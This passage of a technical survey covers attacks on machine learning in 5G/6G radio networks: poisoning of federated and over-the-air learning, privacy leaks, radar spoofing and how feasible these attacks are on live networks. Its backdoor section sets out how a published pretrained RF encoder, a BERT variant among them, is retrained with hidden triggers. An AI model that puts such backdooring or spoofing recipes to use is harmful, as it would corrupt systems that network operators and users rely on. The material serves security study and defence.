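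*Robust aggregation* combines updates in a way that limits the effect of a few extreme ones. The server can take the median of each weight, discard the highest and lowest values before averaging, or cap the size of every update. With a cap of 1 in the example, the malicious device's update can be no lower than −1, which gives a mean of +0.8.

These rules assume that honest devices roughly agree. If all ten devices are honest but the one sending −9 is the only one near a radar, the server receives the same ten numbers, and the median discards the only evidence of the radar. No rule based on these numbers alone can distinguish this case from one in which that device is dishonest.

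Malicious devices can also influence the result more easily when honest devices disagree. If five honest devices send +10 and four send −10, the median is +10. Two malicious devices that also send −10 make it −10, and neither stands out. If all nine honest devices had sent +1, the two could not have changed the median. This problem is likely with radio data because devices in different places have different channels and interference.

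Vo and colleagues cite studies in which attackers who controlled 20 per cent of the devices lowered the model's accuracy by 30 to 80 per cent. They consider such a share unrealistic and note that the effect is often negligible when an attacker controls 0.1 to 1 per cent. Falsifying the updates does more damage than falsifying a device's data but requires access to the model on the device. An attacker could also create fake devices, though on a mobile network each would normally need its own subscription.

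Vo and colleagues therefore consider it more promising for an attacker to jam honest devices while they collect training data. Jamming several channels lowers accuracy in general, while concentrating on a single channel makes the attack targeted. The devices then honestly send updates based on corrupted measurements. If the server discards those updates, it protects the shared model but loses its information about the spectrum where those devices are.

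Range limits this attack, because the jammers that Vo and colleagues describe reach at most 35 metres. In a cell with a radius of 200 metres and evenly spread devices, one such jammer would affect about 3 per cent of the devices, a far smaller share than in the studies that found large losses. It could do more harm in a crowded stadium, or if only a few devices take part in the training.

### When the updates add up in the air

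Sending a separate update from every device uses a lot of airtime. In *over-the-air aggregation*, the devices all transmit at once. Each weight has its own waveform, every device sets that waveform's amplitude to its own value for the weight, and the signals add up on the way to the server. A filter for each waveform then recovers the sum, distorted by fading and noise. The server can extract only this combined update, which *Rethinking Federated Learning Over the Air* (2025) counts as an advantage because each device's contribution stays private.

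The same property prevents the server from using the median. In the example with ten devices, the server receives a sum of 0. It would also receive 0 if five devices had sent +1 and five had sent −1, so it cannot identify an outlier to discard.

An integrity code can't help either, because a device sends an amplitude rather than a message. The server also can't restrict the sum to registered devices. An outsider who transmits the same waveform with the right phase and timing adds to the total, while one with a random phase adds something closer to noise.

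Power sets a limit, because sending −9 takes nine times the amplitude of +1 and therefore 81 times the power, or 19 dB more. A device near the base station might still manage it, since the system has to allow for devices much further away.

In distributed computing, a *Byzantine* device is one that may behave in any way. *Robust Over-the-Air Computation with Type-Based Multiple Access* (2025) describes a simulation in which 50 devices, three of them Byzantine, trained a classifier of handwritten digits. With plain over-the-air addition, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, no better than guessing.

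The paper's remedy is to give each possible value, instead of each weight, its own waveform, such as a separate frequency. The server measures the strength of each frequency to estimate how many devices sent each value. For the ten devices above, it would detect nine at +1 and one at −9, and could take the median without knowing which device sent which value. Without noise, this worked almost as well as a system under no attack. The method needs more airtime, because rounding each value to one of 16 levels takes 16 waveforms, while plain addition takes one. A malicious device could presumably transmit at higher power to be counted several times.

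Another approach is to divide the devices into groups that transmit in turn. With five pairs, the server would receive the sums 2, 2, 2, 2 and −8, and the pair containing the false update would stand out. This takes five times as long as a single transmission, and discarding the pair's sum also discards the honest device's update. Smaller groups also give each device less privacy.

*Byzantine-Resilient Over-the-Air Federated Learning under Zero-Trust Architecture* (Yao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) combines grouping with reputation. The server rates devices by their behaviour in past rounds, adapts the groups to shield some devices from attack, and gives devices different weights in the total. In simulations, this produced more accurate models than existing methods. However, reputation takes time to build, and an attacker could earn a good one before attacking.

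### Models that come from outside

A company can collect less data by starting from a model someone else has trained. For radio fingerprinting, researchers have trained large encoders on unlabelled recordings. An encoder turns a signal into a list of numbers that describes it, and the company then trains a small classifier on those lists to recognize its own devices.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting*, show how to plant a backdoor in such an encoder without any knowledge of the user's devices. The attacker downloads a clean encoder $f$, retrains it into $f'$ and publishes the result as an improved version. Retraining minimizes

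$$\sum_{\text{clean}} \|f'(x) - f(x)\|^2 \;+\; \sum_{\text{triggered}} \|f'(x + t_j) - e_j\|^2$$

The first sum keeps the output for ordinary signals the same as before. The second maps each trigger $t_j$, a short burst of weak noise, to a fixed output $e_j$ chosen by the attacker. Any classifier the user later trains will assign $e_j$ to one device, regardless of which device sent the signal. The attacker doesn't know which device that will be, so it plants eight triggers with very different outputs to cause a variety of errors.

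Zhao and colleagues retrained the encoder on unlabelled recordings from other devices, using a fifth as many as in the original training set. They tested nine encoders on five collections of Wi-Fi and LoRa recordings. The table covers a small version of BERT, a transformer first developed for text, applied directly to I/Q samples.

| Recordings | Devices | Accuracy with the clean encoder | Accuracy with the backdoored encoder | Misidentified with a trigger | Triggers with a distinct wrong answer |
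|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiSig (Wi-Fi) | 130 | 94.4% | 94.9% | 96.8% | 8 of 8 |
| CORES (Wi-Fi) | 58 | 99.5% | 99.6% | 94.1% | 6 of 8 |
| ORACLE (Wi-Fi) | 16 | 92.6% | 89.1% | 92.8% | 7 of 8 |
| NetSTAR (LoRa) | 10 | 96.7% | 96.0% | 84.5% | 6 of 8 |
| Zhao and colleagues' own (LoRa) | 10 | 63.6% | 69.6% | 90.5% | 4 of 8 |

The triggers were about 22 dB weaker than the signal. They lowered accuracy by less than 6 per cent on clean encoders, so nearly all the damage came from the backdoor. With the ten devices in the LoRa recordings, a trigger that always produces the same answer can't succeed much more than 90 per cent of the time, as with the universal attack on fingerprints, so the lower rates there don't mean that the attack failed.

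A cautious user might retrain part of the encoder on their own clean data. In most of the tests this hardly helped, and the attack's success first dropped slightly when the user retrained 60 per cent of the BERT encoder's weights. Retraining that much also gives up some of the savings from using a ready-made encoder.

Zhao and colleagues added the triggers to recorded data on a computer. An attacker with its own transmitter could build a trigger into the signal it sends. If a network uses the classifier to decide which devices may join, an unauthorized device might try all eight triggers and need only one that makes it look like an authorized device. The experiments didn't test this, because every signal came from a device that the classifier was trained to recognize.

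Outsourced training gives an attacker even more freedom. In *A Channel-Triggered Backdoor Attack on Wireless Semantic Image Reconstruction*, the attacker controls the entire training process and then delivers the finished model. When the radio channel triggers the backdoor, the receiver outputs an image the attacker chose in advance. The attacker has little control over when the backdoor is triggered on a real link.

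A phone maker that accepts encoder weights under Release 20 would be in a similar position to someone who downloads a model. As 3GPP describes this option, the weights come without the target CSI, the channel descriptions that the encoder was trained to convey, so the phone maker would have less data for checking the encoder. It also couldn't retrain the encoder freely, because the retrained encoder must still match the decoder in the base station.

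The small size of these encoders offers limited protection. Zhao and colleagues found that adding more triggers made backdoors less reliable in small encoders. But the attack still generally succeeded on their smallest transformer, which had about 600,000 weights, only slightly more than the 500,000 that 3GPP is aiming for. A CSI encoder does a different job, and it is not known whether one of that size could hide a useful backdoor.

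## What sensing data and trained models reveal

The attacks in the earlier sections make a model give wrong answers. Privacy attacks leave its answers alone and extract information instead. Four different things can leak:

| What leaks | Example | What the attacker observes |
|---|---|---|
| The content of sensed data | When a radar is on | The encoder's output on its way to the base station |
| A device's position | Where a phone's owner sleeps | Channel and beam reports, or a stored dataset |
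| Membership in a training set | Whether a certain device helped train a fingerprint classifier | Signals on the air and the classifier's decisions |
| The model itself | A copy of a vendor's beam predictor | The model's inputs and outputs |

### Where a phone was when it measured the channel

A base station uses CSI to aim at a phone, so CSI has to contain the phone's direction. If two neighbouring antennas are half a wavelength apart and the phone is at an angle $\theta$ from straight ahead, their signals reach the phone with a phase difference of

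$$\phi = \pi \sin \theta$$

At 30°, the difference is a quarter of a turn. Anyone who reads the report can run the calculation backwards.

A beam report shows a phone's direction even more clearly. If 32 beams cover 120 degrees, the best beam places a phone 500 metres away within a strip about 33 metres wide. The base station also tells each phone how early to transmit, in steps that correspond to 78 metres of distance when the subcarriers are 15 kHz apart. 5G encrypts neither the beam reports nor these timing commands. Together they place the phone within an area of about 33 by 78 metres, as long as the strongest path is direct and not reflected off a building.

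Reflections help with indoor positioning because the models recognize a spot by its pattern of echoes. Kontes and colleagues note that a model in a phone needs labels, which are true positions in the particular area, for training, fine-tuning and checking that it still works. They suggest that the network could switch on cameras or other sensors to get labels where ordinary positioning is unreliable. The training set for a positioning model is therefore a record of where phones were, and if the network does this, some of those positions come from cameras or other sensors.

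A dataset can still pose a risk after its labels are removed. Kontes and colleagues mention *channel charting*, which uses channel measurements alone, without coordinates, to build a map where similar measurements lie close together. Engineers want this because true positions are expensive to collect. But someone who obtained an unlabelled dataset could presumably make such a map too, then use a few known positions to align it with the building.

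An eavesdropper with several antennas can already find a phone's direction from its transmissions, and the operator can locate its subscribers without a neural network. The new risk comes mainly from storing measurements, because the logs may go to equipment vendors and chip makers, which until now had no reason to hold them. A single position is rarely sensitive, but a series of them shows where someone lives and works, even if the records contain only a temporary identifier. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about continuously shared data in their survey of security in future networks. Blurring one measurement isn't enough, because the attacker can use the whole history.

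Sarikaya and Schott (2025), in *Security and Privacy Implications of 3GPP AI/ML Services for 6G*, argue that sending location data from a phone to a base station without the user's consent is a privacy problem. In February 2026, 3GPP's security group discussed whether users must agree to the collection of data for training models in the network, but the chair found no consensus among the companies, according to meeting notes from 3GPP (2026). Sarikaya and Schott also write that RRC messages, which carry such location data, have no protection over the air, but this is true only until the phone and the network activate security.

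### Was this device in the training set?

*Membership inference* is an attack that determines whether a given example was in a model's training set. It works because a neural network usually fits its training examples a little better than new ones. A fingerprint classifier might assign 99 per cent confidence to a packet it trained on and 90 per cent to a new packet from the same device.

Because a radio attacker usually can't query the classifier and read its confidence, it has to work indirectly:

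1. It records signals on the air and notes what the base station does next, such as admitting a device or ignoring it.
2. It trains a surrogate classifier on these recordings, with the base station's decisions as labels.
3. It trains a second network, the inference model, to tell from the surrogate's output whether an example belonged to the training set.
4. It records the signal it is interested in, runs the surrogate on it and gives the output to the inference model.

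The attacker never has the exact example that the base station stored, because the device's signal reaches them through different channels. If the device sends $x$, the base station records $h_b x$ and the attacker records $h_a x$. If nothing moves, the two recordings differ by a fixed factor $h_b / h_a$, and the surrogate can learn to work with the attacker's version. If the device moves, the factor changes, and the attacker's recordings are less informative about the base station's.

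Shi, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu simulated an early attack of this kind in *Over-the-Air Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Threats* (2020). The target classifier identified devices by their waveform, hardware and channel. The reported success rate was more than 88 per cent, depending on the waveform and channel conditions. Shi and Sagduyu later proposed a defence that trains its own version of the inference model and uses it to mislead the attacker.

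A success rate of 88 per cent is less useful to an attacker than it seems if members are rare. Suppose one signal in a hundred was in the training set, and the attack is right 88 per cent of the time for both members and non-members. Out of 10,000 signals, it correctly flags 88 members and wrongly flags 1,188 non-members, so 93 per cent of its flags are wrong.

When a base station admits a device based on its fingerprint, anyone who sees the decision already knows that the classifier was trained on that device, so membership inference adds little. It reveals more when the attacker cannot see these decisions, or wants to know under which channel conditions the operator collected its training data. An attacker who knows those conditions could choose a place or time at which the classifier is weak.

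### Reading a learned code

In the spectrum-sensing system described earlier, the device's encoder turns 64 I/Q samples into one complex number. One argument for the design is that, without the base station's network, an outsider who intercepts this number can't tell what the device detected.

That protection is weak when there are only two possible answers. An eavesdropper who plots the intercepted numbers should see two clusters, one for each answer, even without a model. One hint, such as knowing that the radar is usually off, is then enough to tell which cluster is which. The argument also holds only if the eavesdropper has no examples with known answers, and these are easy to get when the eavesdropper can also receive the radio signal being sensed.

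Liu and colleagues describe research showing that the timing of messages alone can also reveal the state of the environment to a passive observer. For example, if a sensor transmits only when it detects a radar, each transmission reveals the radar's presence, however strong the encryption.

*Model inversion* is more ambitious, because the attacker tries to reconstruct the original input from the encoder's output $z$. An attacker who has the encoder $E$ can search for an input that would have produced that output:

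$$\hat x = \arg\min_x \; \|E(x) - z\|^2 + \lambda R(x)$$

The term $R(x)$ penalizes implausible inputs, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. An attacker without the encoder's weights can collect many input-output pairs, for example from a captured device, and train a network to map outputs back to inputs.

How well an attacker can reconstruct a recording depends on how much the encoder discarded. The sensing device compresses 128 real numbers into two, so a vast number of different recordings produce the same output. An attacker can recover the label but not the waveform. For this system, it is therefore true both that the encoder hides the recording and that an eavesdropper can read the result.

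A CSI encoder, by contrast, is designed so that the receiver can rebuild its input, which means the decoder can serve as an inversion attack. An eavesdropper who receives the bits correctly and has a matching decoder gets the same channel description as the base station, which reveals the phone's direction. The same applies to learned links that send pictures.

### Why a learned code isn't encryption

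Encryption stays secure even if the attacker knows everything about the method except the key, which users can change at any time. A learned encoder has no key, so its only secret is its weights. These may be the same in millions of phones, and replacing them means retraining and redistributing the model. The encoder also gives similar outputs for similar inputs, which helps it cope with noise but severely weakens secrecy.

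Liu and colleagues identify a further weakness in systems that merge compression and error protection. Unlike conventional codes, these systems do not fail abruptly. The received signal is always correlated with the original data, so even a distant eavesdropper can form some estimate of that data.

One scheme that Liu and colleagues describe makes such a code compatible with encryption by rounding the encoder's output to a finite set of points and encrypting those points before transmission. Its security rests on *learning with errors*, the problem of solving a large set of linear equations that contain small random errors. The scheme aims for a standard guarantee that an attacker who chooses two messages and receives the encryption of one can't work out which was encrypted in any practical amount of time. For a sensor that sends one number per window, it would be simpler to round the number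 to a few bits and send them as ordinary encrypted data.

Encryption doesn't protect the data from the base station itself. Liu and colleagues give the example of facial-recognition features, which can reveal who someone is even if nobody reconstructs the picture. In the radio case, a base station that needs only the modulation type might also learn which device was transmitting. They formulate the designer's problem as choosing an output $Z$ for the data $X$ that solves

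$$\min \; I(X;Z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(U;Z) \ge R_u, \quad I(S;Z) \le R_s$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity tells about another. $U$ is what the receiver needs, $S$ is what should stay private, and $R_u$ and $R_s$ are the limits the designer sets. If $U$ and $S$ are closely related, no encoder can satisfy strict limits on both. Other methods train the encoder to put the private features where the eavesdropper's channel is too poor to recover them. These methods depend on assumptions about the eavesdropper's channel, which the designer usually doesn't know.

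### Copying the model

An attacker needs many more queries to train a surrogate for a neural network than for a linear classifier. If a linear classifier takes 128 real numbers as input and returns its exact score, 129 well-chosen queries are enough, because they give 129 equations for the 128 weights and the constant.

A subscriber can often collect a model's answers directly. A phone that reports signal strengths to a beam predictor chooses the input and then sees which beam the base station uses. Kontes and colleagues raise, but don't test, a risk to the phone's own model. If the phone reports that model's predictions so that the network can monitor them, whoever receives the reports could use them to copy the model.

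By a rough estimate, an attacker might need 31,250 reports to copy a CSI encoder with 500,000 weights, which would take 21 minutes to collect at one report every 40 milliseconds. This assumes that each weight is stored at 8 bits, for a total of 4 million bits, and that each report contains 128 bits of new information. The actual number could be higher because real reports overlap a lot, or lower because a useful imitation doesn't need every weight. The attacker also needs the channel measurement behind each report. The phone's owner may be able to get it, but an eavesdropper has only the outputs. The owner might find it easier to look for the weights in the phone's software.

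A vendor whose model is copied loses its trade secret. The attacker can also use the copy as a surrogate for computing adversarial perturbations, or as a decoder for reading other people's reports.

### What a model update gives away

The raw data stays on the device in federated learning, but the updates can give it away. Sarikaya and Schott note that these may be gradients, and a gradient can contain the data almost literally. Suppose that the first layer of a network computes $Wx + b$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to that result. For a single training example,

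$$\nabla_W L = g\,x^{T}, \qquad \nabla_b L = g$$

The server can recover the input by dividing a row of the weight gradient by the matching entry of the bias gradient. For the I/Q sample 0.75 + 0.34j from the beginning, if one entry of $g$ is 0.2, the corresponding row of the weight gradient contains 0.150 and 0.068, and the bias gradient contains 0.2. Division returns 0.75 and 0.34. If the device averages over many examples, the server gets a mixture that is much harder to separate. Encrypting the update in transit keeps out eavesdroppers, but the server can still read it.

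*Differential privacy* limits what anyone can learn about one participant. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of training data that differ only in one device's contribution. A randomized training method $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S]$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that the result would have been about equally likely without that device. If a device is as likely to have been included as not, a membership inference attack on the result can be right at most $e^\varepsilon/(1+e^\varepsilon)$ of the time. This limit is 73 per cent for $\varepsilon = 1$ and over 99 per cent for $\varepsilon = 5$. To guarantee that attacks are right less often than the 88 per cent in the 2020 simulation, $\varepsilon$ has to be below 2.

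The usual way to provide differential privacy in federated learning is to shorten any update that exceeds a maximum length and add random noise to the sum of the updates. With Gaussian noise, the definition of differential privacy needs a small extra term to allow for rare failures. The noise reduces the model's accuracy. For example, if a model has 500,000 weights and the maximum update length is 1, an update of that length, spread evenly, changes each weight by about 0.0014. If the noise added to each weight of the sum has a standard deviation of 1, averaging over ten devices reduces it to 0.1, which is still about 70 times that change. With 1,000 devices, it is 0.001, somewhat less than the change. If the devices don't trust the server and each adds its own noise with a standard deviation of 1, the averaged noise with 1,000 devices is about 22 times the change.

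Training over many rounds averages out some of the noise, but each round weakens the privacy guarantee. A smaller model or a looser privacy limit also reduces the effect of the noise. Differential privacy reduces accuracy much less in a network with thousands of participating phones than in one with a handful of sensors. It protects only each participant's contribution, so the model can still reveal a radar that a thousand phones all recorded.

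### Networks that sense people and objects

In *integrated sensing and communication* (ISAC), the network uses its radio signals as radar to detect objects and people that may carry no radio. A base station transmits a signal, receives the echo, and calculates the distance from the delay and the speed from the shift in frequency. People can't refuse to be detected and may not know that it is happening. The news site heise reports on a study by ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, according to which AI models could infer highly sensitive information from such measurements, well beyond their original purpose. The study lists 15 key security and privacy issues (ETSI, 2026).

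3GPP's security group has its own study, TR 33.777. It has a narrow scope, the sensing of flying objects such as drones by a base station whose transmitter and receiver are in the same place. The February 2026 draft, 3GPP's *Study on Security and Privacy Aspects of Integrated Sensing and Communication* (2026), lists five key issues:

| Key issue | Threats in the draft | Potential requirements in the draft |
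|---|---|---|
| Requests for sensing and delivery of results | Unauthorized use; reading, changing, injecting or replaying messages | Mutual authentication, authorization, encryption, integrity and replay protection |
| Sensing operations inside the network | Abuse of the service; the same attacks on control messages and sensing data | Authorization, encryption, integrity and replay protection |
| Privacy | Leaks of private information in sensing data | "A mechanism to mitigate privacy threats", still to be refined |
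| False echoes and jamming | For further study | For further study |
| Unauthorized passive sensing | For further study | For further study |

The draft contains ten proposed solutions, seven for the first issue and three for the second, which reuse existing tools such as access tokens and encrypted connections. All ten protect messages (payload integrity), but none verifies that an echo came from a real drone (acquisition integrity). The draft's only conclusion is that existing mechanisms suffice when an outside company requests sensing. *Where it stands, read off the paper trail*, a guide to 3GPP's documents, reports that the draft had reached version 0.6.0 by August 2026 and that the study was still running, so the open entries may have changed.

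### False echoes

An attacker can make a base station detect a drone that isn't there or miss a real one. To fake a drone, the attacker receives the base station's signal, delays it and sends it back. Each extra microsecond of delay makes the drone appear 150 metres further away. At 3.5 GHz, shifting the signal's frequency by 233 Hz makes the drone appear to move at 10 metres per second. According to the 3GPP draft, an attacker could also imitate the small frequency variations produced by spinning rotors. To hide a real drone, the attacker can mask its echo with noise.

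This takes remarkably little power. An object with a radar cross-section $\sigma$ at a distance $R$ returns as much as a transmitter at the same place with a power of

$$P_{\text{fake}} = \frac{P \sigma}{4 \pi R^2}$$

where $P$ is the base station's power, counting the gain from its beam. With 10,000 watts, a small drone of 0.01 square metres and a distance of one kilometre, that is 8 microwatts. If the attacker is outside the beam and the base station receives its signal 30 dB more weakly, it needs 8 milliwatts, still less than a phone can transmit.

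NTT DOCOMO, a Japanese operator, and CableLabs, the cable industry's research laboratory, raised the issue of active attacks in *pCR KI on active attacks* (2025), a contribution to 3GPP. Xiaomi, Huawei, ZTE and OPPO replied in *Update to Key Issue #4* (2026) that such attacks are "operationally infeasible". They argued that attackers don't know the sensing parameters or the state of the channel, that drowning out an echo is easy to detect, and that sensing from several sites is harder to fool. They also argued that sensing needs no new requirement because active attacks threaten all radio systems.

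The first reason is weak when the attacker repeats the signal, because a repeater copies the waveform without needing its parameters in advance. Liu and colleagues describe relays that do this, and two real-time systems, mmSpoofing and MadRadar, that estimate a radar's waveform and forge a matching one. Both systems attack car radars, whose regular sweeps are easier to imitate than a 5G signal, so they don't establish whether such attacks would work against base stations. A repeater can only add delay, so it can't make a false drone appear nearer than the repeater unless it can predict the signal.

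The second reason is true but may not help much. An operator who notices the noise knows something is wrong but still can't see the drone. The third reason is stronger, because a false echo would have to be consistent at every site, but the study assumes a transmitter and receiver in one place.

Liu and colleagues also describe a method in which the attacker controls a panel that reflects radio waves with adjustable phase. The panel can create false paths or cancel real ones without transmitting anything, so a search for unexpected transmitters would not find it.

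### Using someone else's radar

A base station's sensing signal scatters in all directions, and an attacker can set up a receiver to use the echoes. DOCOMO and CableLabs also raised this in *pCR KI on passive unauthorized sensing* (2025). According to the 3GPP draft, this method is attractive because the attacker transmits nothing and is hard to detect, and because the operator's antenna may be higher up or closer to the target than any the attacker could install.

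The receiver compares the echo with the direct signal from the base station. If the echo arrives 1 microsecond later, its path was 300 metres longer, which places the object somewhere on an ellipse with the base station and the receiver at its foci. A second receiver gives another ellipse, and the object is at a point where the two ellipses cross.

In *Update to Key Issue #5* (2026), the same four companies answered that the attacker would get poor results, because the echoes are weak, the waveform is unknown, and the receiver's clock doesn't match the base station's. They added that a sensitive receiver emits a little noise from its own oscillator, which the operator could detect, but they don't say from what distance. The attacker can largely overcome the waveform and clock problems by using the direct signal as a reference, as passive radars do with broadcast transmitters. In a margin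 comment, a reviewer objects that it is too early to rule out a requirement.

The sensed object can also be an eavesdropper. Liu and colleagues note that when a base station uses one signal for both sensing and data, it sends the data toward the target. A drone being sensed therefore receives a strong signal carrying other users' traffic, and only encryption stops it from reading the contents.

Huawei, HiSilicon and ZTE proposed in *Conclude to the Key Issues of signal attacks* (2026) that 3GPP write no specifications on false echoes or passive sensing in this release. ZTE, Xiaomi and Huawei proposed the same for privacy in *Conclusion for KI#3* (2026), along with the principle that sensing results should contain only the information the customer requested. The February draft includes neither proposal. The principle would stop a customer who asks about drones from learning about the people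 underneath them, but it would not limit what the base station measures or what a customer may request.

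## Can these attacks be carried out on working networks?

Researchers tested most of the attacks described so far in simulation. The argument that these attacks threaten real networks has five premises:

1. The network runs a neural component that an attacker could target.
2. The attacker can learn enough about that component to design an attack.
3. The attacker's signal or report reaches the component in the intended form.
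4. The attack does more harm than cheap jamming would.
5. The attack escapes the operator's notice for long enough to matter.

The attack fails if any of the first three conditions is not met. The fourth and fifth determine whether an attacker would bother with it. All five must hold for the same attack. An attack on a neural receiver has not been shown to work if precise timing was demonstrated only against a conventional receiver and the neural receiver's fragility only in simulation.

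### What operators have switched on

Neural networks already make decisions on commercial radio links. The best-documented example is *link adaptation*, in which the base station sets the data rate for each block by choosing a modulation and an amount of error correction. Too low a rate wastes airtime, while too high a rate makes the block fail, so the base station has to send it again. Conventional software makes this choice with fixed rules. Ericsson's AI-native Scheduler for Link Adaptation instead runs a neural network on the base station's hardware to predict how radio conditions will change.

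In May 2026, Ericsson (2026) announced large-scale commercial trials of this software on T-Mobile's live traffic in the United States, with up to 15 per cent higher download throughput. Orange Spain tried it on its live network in Madrid in July, according to Telecompaper's *Ericsson and Orange Spain complete Europe's first live AI RAN trial*. After a test in North London in September, BT completed a commercial deployment across the London network of its mobile brand EE, according to Voice&Data's *BT and Ericsson deploy AI scheduler across EE's London network*. BT puts the average gain in download throughput at 26 per cent.

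*Ericsson says telco-grade AI RAN must deliver measurable gains at scale* (Tomás, 2026) reports that about 15 Ericsson customers have live deployments or trials of AI in the radio network. *AI-RAN gets real* (Blackman, 2026) reports gains on the live network of the Australian operator Optus, but also a warning from SK Telecom that it is still hard to extend such functions across equipment from several manufacturers. The performance figures come from companies that make or use the software, so they may overstate the gains, but the first premise only requires that the software is running.

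| Function | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Link adaptation | In commercial use in London, in trials elsewhere |
| AI-managed beamforming and positioning | Ericsson products, with the first features due in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Beam and CSI prediction under Release 19 | Specified by 3GPP, which doesn't mean that operators use it |
| Two-sided CSI compression | No finished standard |
| Neural receivers | Over-the-air research tests; a manufacturer could add one without a standard |

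The second row comes from ETN's *Ericsson vie tekoälyn tukiasemaan*, a Finnish report on Ericsson's software. Some of the hardware is ready too. TelecomTalk's *Ericsson Launches AI-Ready RAN Portfolio Ahead of MWC 2026* (2026) reproduces a press release about radios with built-in neural-network accelerators. However, "AI-managed" doesn't necessarily mean that a neural network makes the decision.

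The first premise is therefore true, but mainly for link adaptation, which researchers have rarely attacked. Most of the attacks in the earlier sections target modulation classifiers, learned codes, neural receivers or CSI compression. According to Voice&Data, the link-adaptation software uses channel state information and other data from devices. An attacker could therefore try to influence it with false or disturbed channel reports, but how the software would respond is an open question.

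### What an attacker can find out

An outsider can't download the neural network from a base station because the operator protects the weights, and even the model's outputs may be visible only from inside the network. Apruzzese, Vladimirov and colleagues (2022) argued in *Wild Networks* that the usual white-box and black-box assumptions "essentially imply a full security breach" when the model is inside a 5G network.

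Researchers proposed a weaker, *myopic* attacker, who uses only their own legitimate devices and never sees the model's output. In tests on six prototypes built from public data, covering functions such as predicting channel quality, this attacker did less damage than white-box or black-box attackers but needed far less access. No 5G system with machine learning was available to researchers at the time. Such systems now carry commercial traffic, but commercial use doesn't give outsiders access to the models' weights.

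An attacker can have good access to a model while knowing little about its design, so *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (Habler, Bitton and colleagues, 2022) treats access and knowledge as separate requirements. For example, an Open RAN controller stores measurements from base stations in a shared database, where a malicious app in the controller may be able to read another app's inputs and decisions without seeing that app's model weights.

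In *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks on a small over-the-air LTE/5G network. The base station and the phone's radio were USRP B210 software-defined radios, and a third transmitter sometimes interfered with the phone's signal. The target app used a small convolutional network to detect interference in spectrograms. When it detected interference, the base station adapted its modulation and coding to the conditions; otherwise, the base station used a fixed setting.

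The attacker recorded 3,000 spectrograms along with the target app's decisions and trained surrogate models to reproduce those decisions. It then used a surrogate to compute a universal perturbation, which it added to new spectrograms before the target app read them. In the table, $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel value.

| Surrogate | Agreement with the target | Target's accuracy at $\varepsilon$ = 0.2 | Target's accuracy at $\varepsilon$ = 0.5 |
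|---|---|---|---|
| Same design as the target | 98.9% | 72.9% | 35.8% |
| DenseNet121 | 99.6% | 89.2% | 37.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | 82.8% | 92.7% | 59.8% |
| One layer | 62.3% | 97.4% | 72.0% |
| ResNet50 | 98.8% | 93.3% | 76.4% |

A surrogate can match the target's outputs without sharing its weaknesses. ResNet50 agreed with the target almost every time, but the perturbation made with it did the least damage at $\varepsilon$ = 0.5. An attacker who can't test perturbations on the target may not know which surrogate to trust.

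The perturbations were also large. The pixel values apparently run from 0 to 1, so the strongest DenseNet121 perturbation changed them by an average of 16 per cent of the full range. At $\varepsilon$ = 0.1 the target was still 98.8 per cent accurate. Half the spectrograms contained interference, so a target that classified every spectrogram as clean would be 50 per cent accurate.

The main reason for using a universal perturbation was speed, because it can be computed in advance. Computing a separate perturbation for each spectrogram took 1.4 seconds with MobileNetV2 and 4 seconds with DenseNet121, while this kind of controller has to complete its decisions within a second. The attacker would have missed 64.5 and 87.5 per cent of the spectrograms respectively, which implies that a new one arrived every half second. The delay probably has more to do with the computer than with the method,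 because a modern graphics processor should compute a single gradient for such a small picture in well under a second.

In the full network test, the universal perturbation prevented the app from detecting interference correctly. The base station kept its fixed setting, throughput fell and the block error rate rose. Individual perturbations had a less consistent effect because many came too late. Gajjar and colleagues used MobileNetV2 as the surrogate for both methods. The surrogate's speed doesn't matter for a universal perturbation, which is computed in advance, so using the more damaging DenseNet121 pattern might have made that attack stronger.

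The same researchers also attacked an app that saves power by switching off extra cells when demand is low, this time on a network emulator. With MobileNetV2 as the surrogate and $\varepsilon$ = 0.5, a universal perturbation produced the attacker's chosen decision 69 per cent of the time. In one run the attacker switched off two of the six extra cells at a busy time, and throughput dropped sharply. Controllers make such decisions over minutes or hours, so the attacker has less need to be fast.

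In both tests, the attacker changed data inside the controller and transmitted no perturbation. The attack requires a malicious or compromised app with permission to alter another app's input, which Open RAN's access controls should prevent. An app with that permission might not need adversarial machine learning, because it could substitute an old, clean spectrogram for one that shows interference. The experiment is therefore better evidence that badly protected databases are dangerous than that small perturbations are.

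### Getting a signal to arrive as intended

An attacker outside the network has to transmit at the right moment. The best evidence that this is possible comes from *uplink overshadowing*, an attack that doesn't involve neural networks. The attacker transmits a message in the same time and frequency slot as a phone, but with a slightly stronger signal. The base station decodes the attacker's message instead of the phone's, and the phone gets no sign of the replacement.

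*5Gone* (Erni, Kotuliak and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated such an attack against standalone 5G networks, which don't rely on 4G equipment. Commercial base stations can give a phone less than 500 microseconds to transmit after receiving permission, and earlier open-source phone software was too slow. 5Gone used a software-defined radio and an ordinary desktop computer, and took an average of 363 microseconds in the most demanding test. It failed once in 1,151 attempts.

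When 64 simulated phones repeatedly tried to join the same cell in the laboratory, the attack blocked every attempt. With an operator's permission, Erni and colleagues also tried attacks on phone identities on its live base station, targeting their own phones. These worked on six phone models. A seventh couldn't connect to the public network, so the researchers tested it in the laboratory. In one test, a phone had no mobile service for more than 17 hours, until the researchers ended the experiment. The conditions favoured the attacker, because the cell was small and the attacker could receive its signal clearly.

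These results show that an attacker can match a 5G network's timing, frequency and power, but not that it can align an adversarial perturbation with another device's signal. That is harder because an overshadowing message includes its own pilots, which the base station uses to measure the attacker's channel and correct its phase. A perturbation has to combine with the other device's signal, and the base station can't use that signal's pilots to correct for the attacker's channel.

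The difference matters most for timing. With 30 kHz subcarriers, 5G's guard interval is about 2.3 microseconds, so a complete message that arrives 1 microsecond late is still readable. But the delay $\tau$ also rotates the phase of each subcarrier by a different amount, and the rotation across a band of width $B$ adds up to

$$B\tau = 100\ \text{MHz} \times 1\ \mu\text{s} = 100 \text{ full turns}$$

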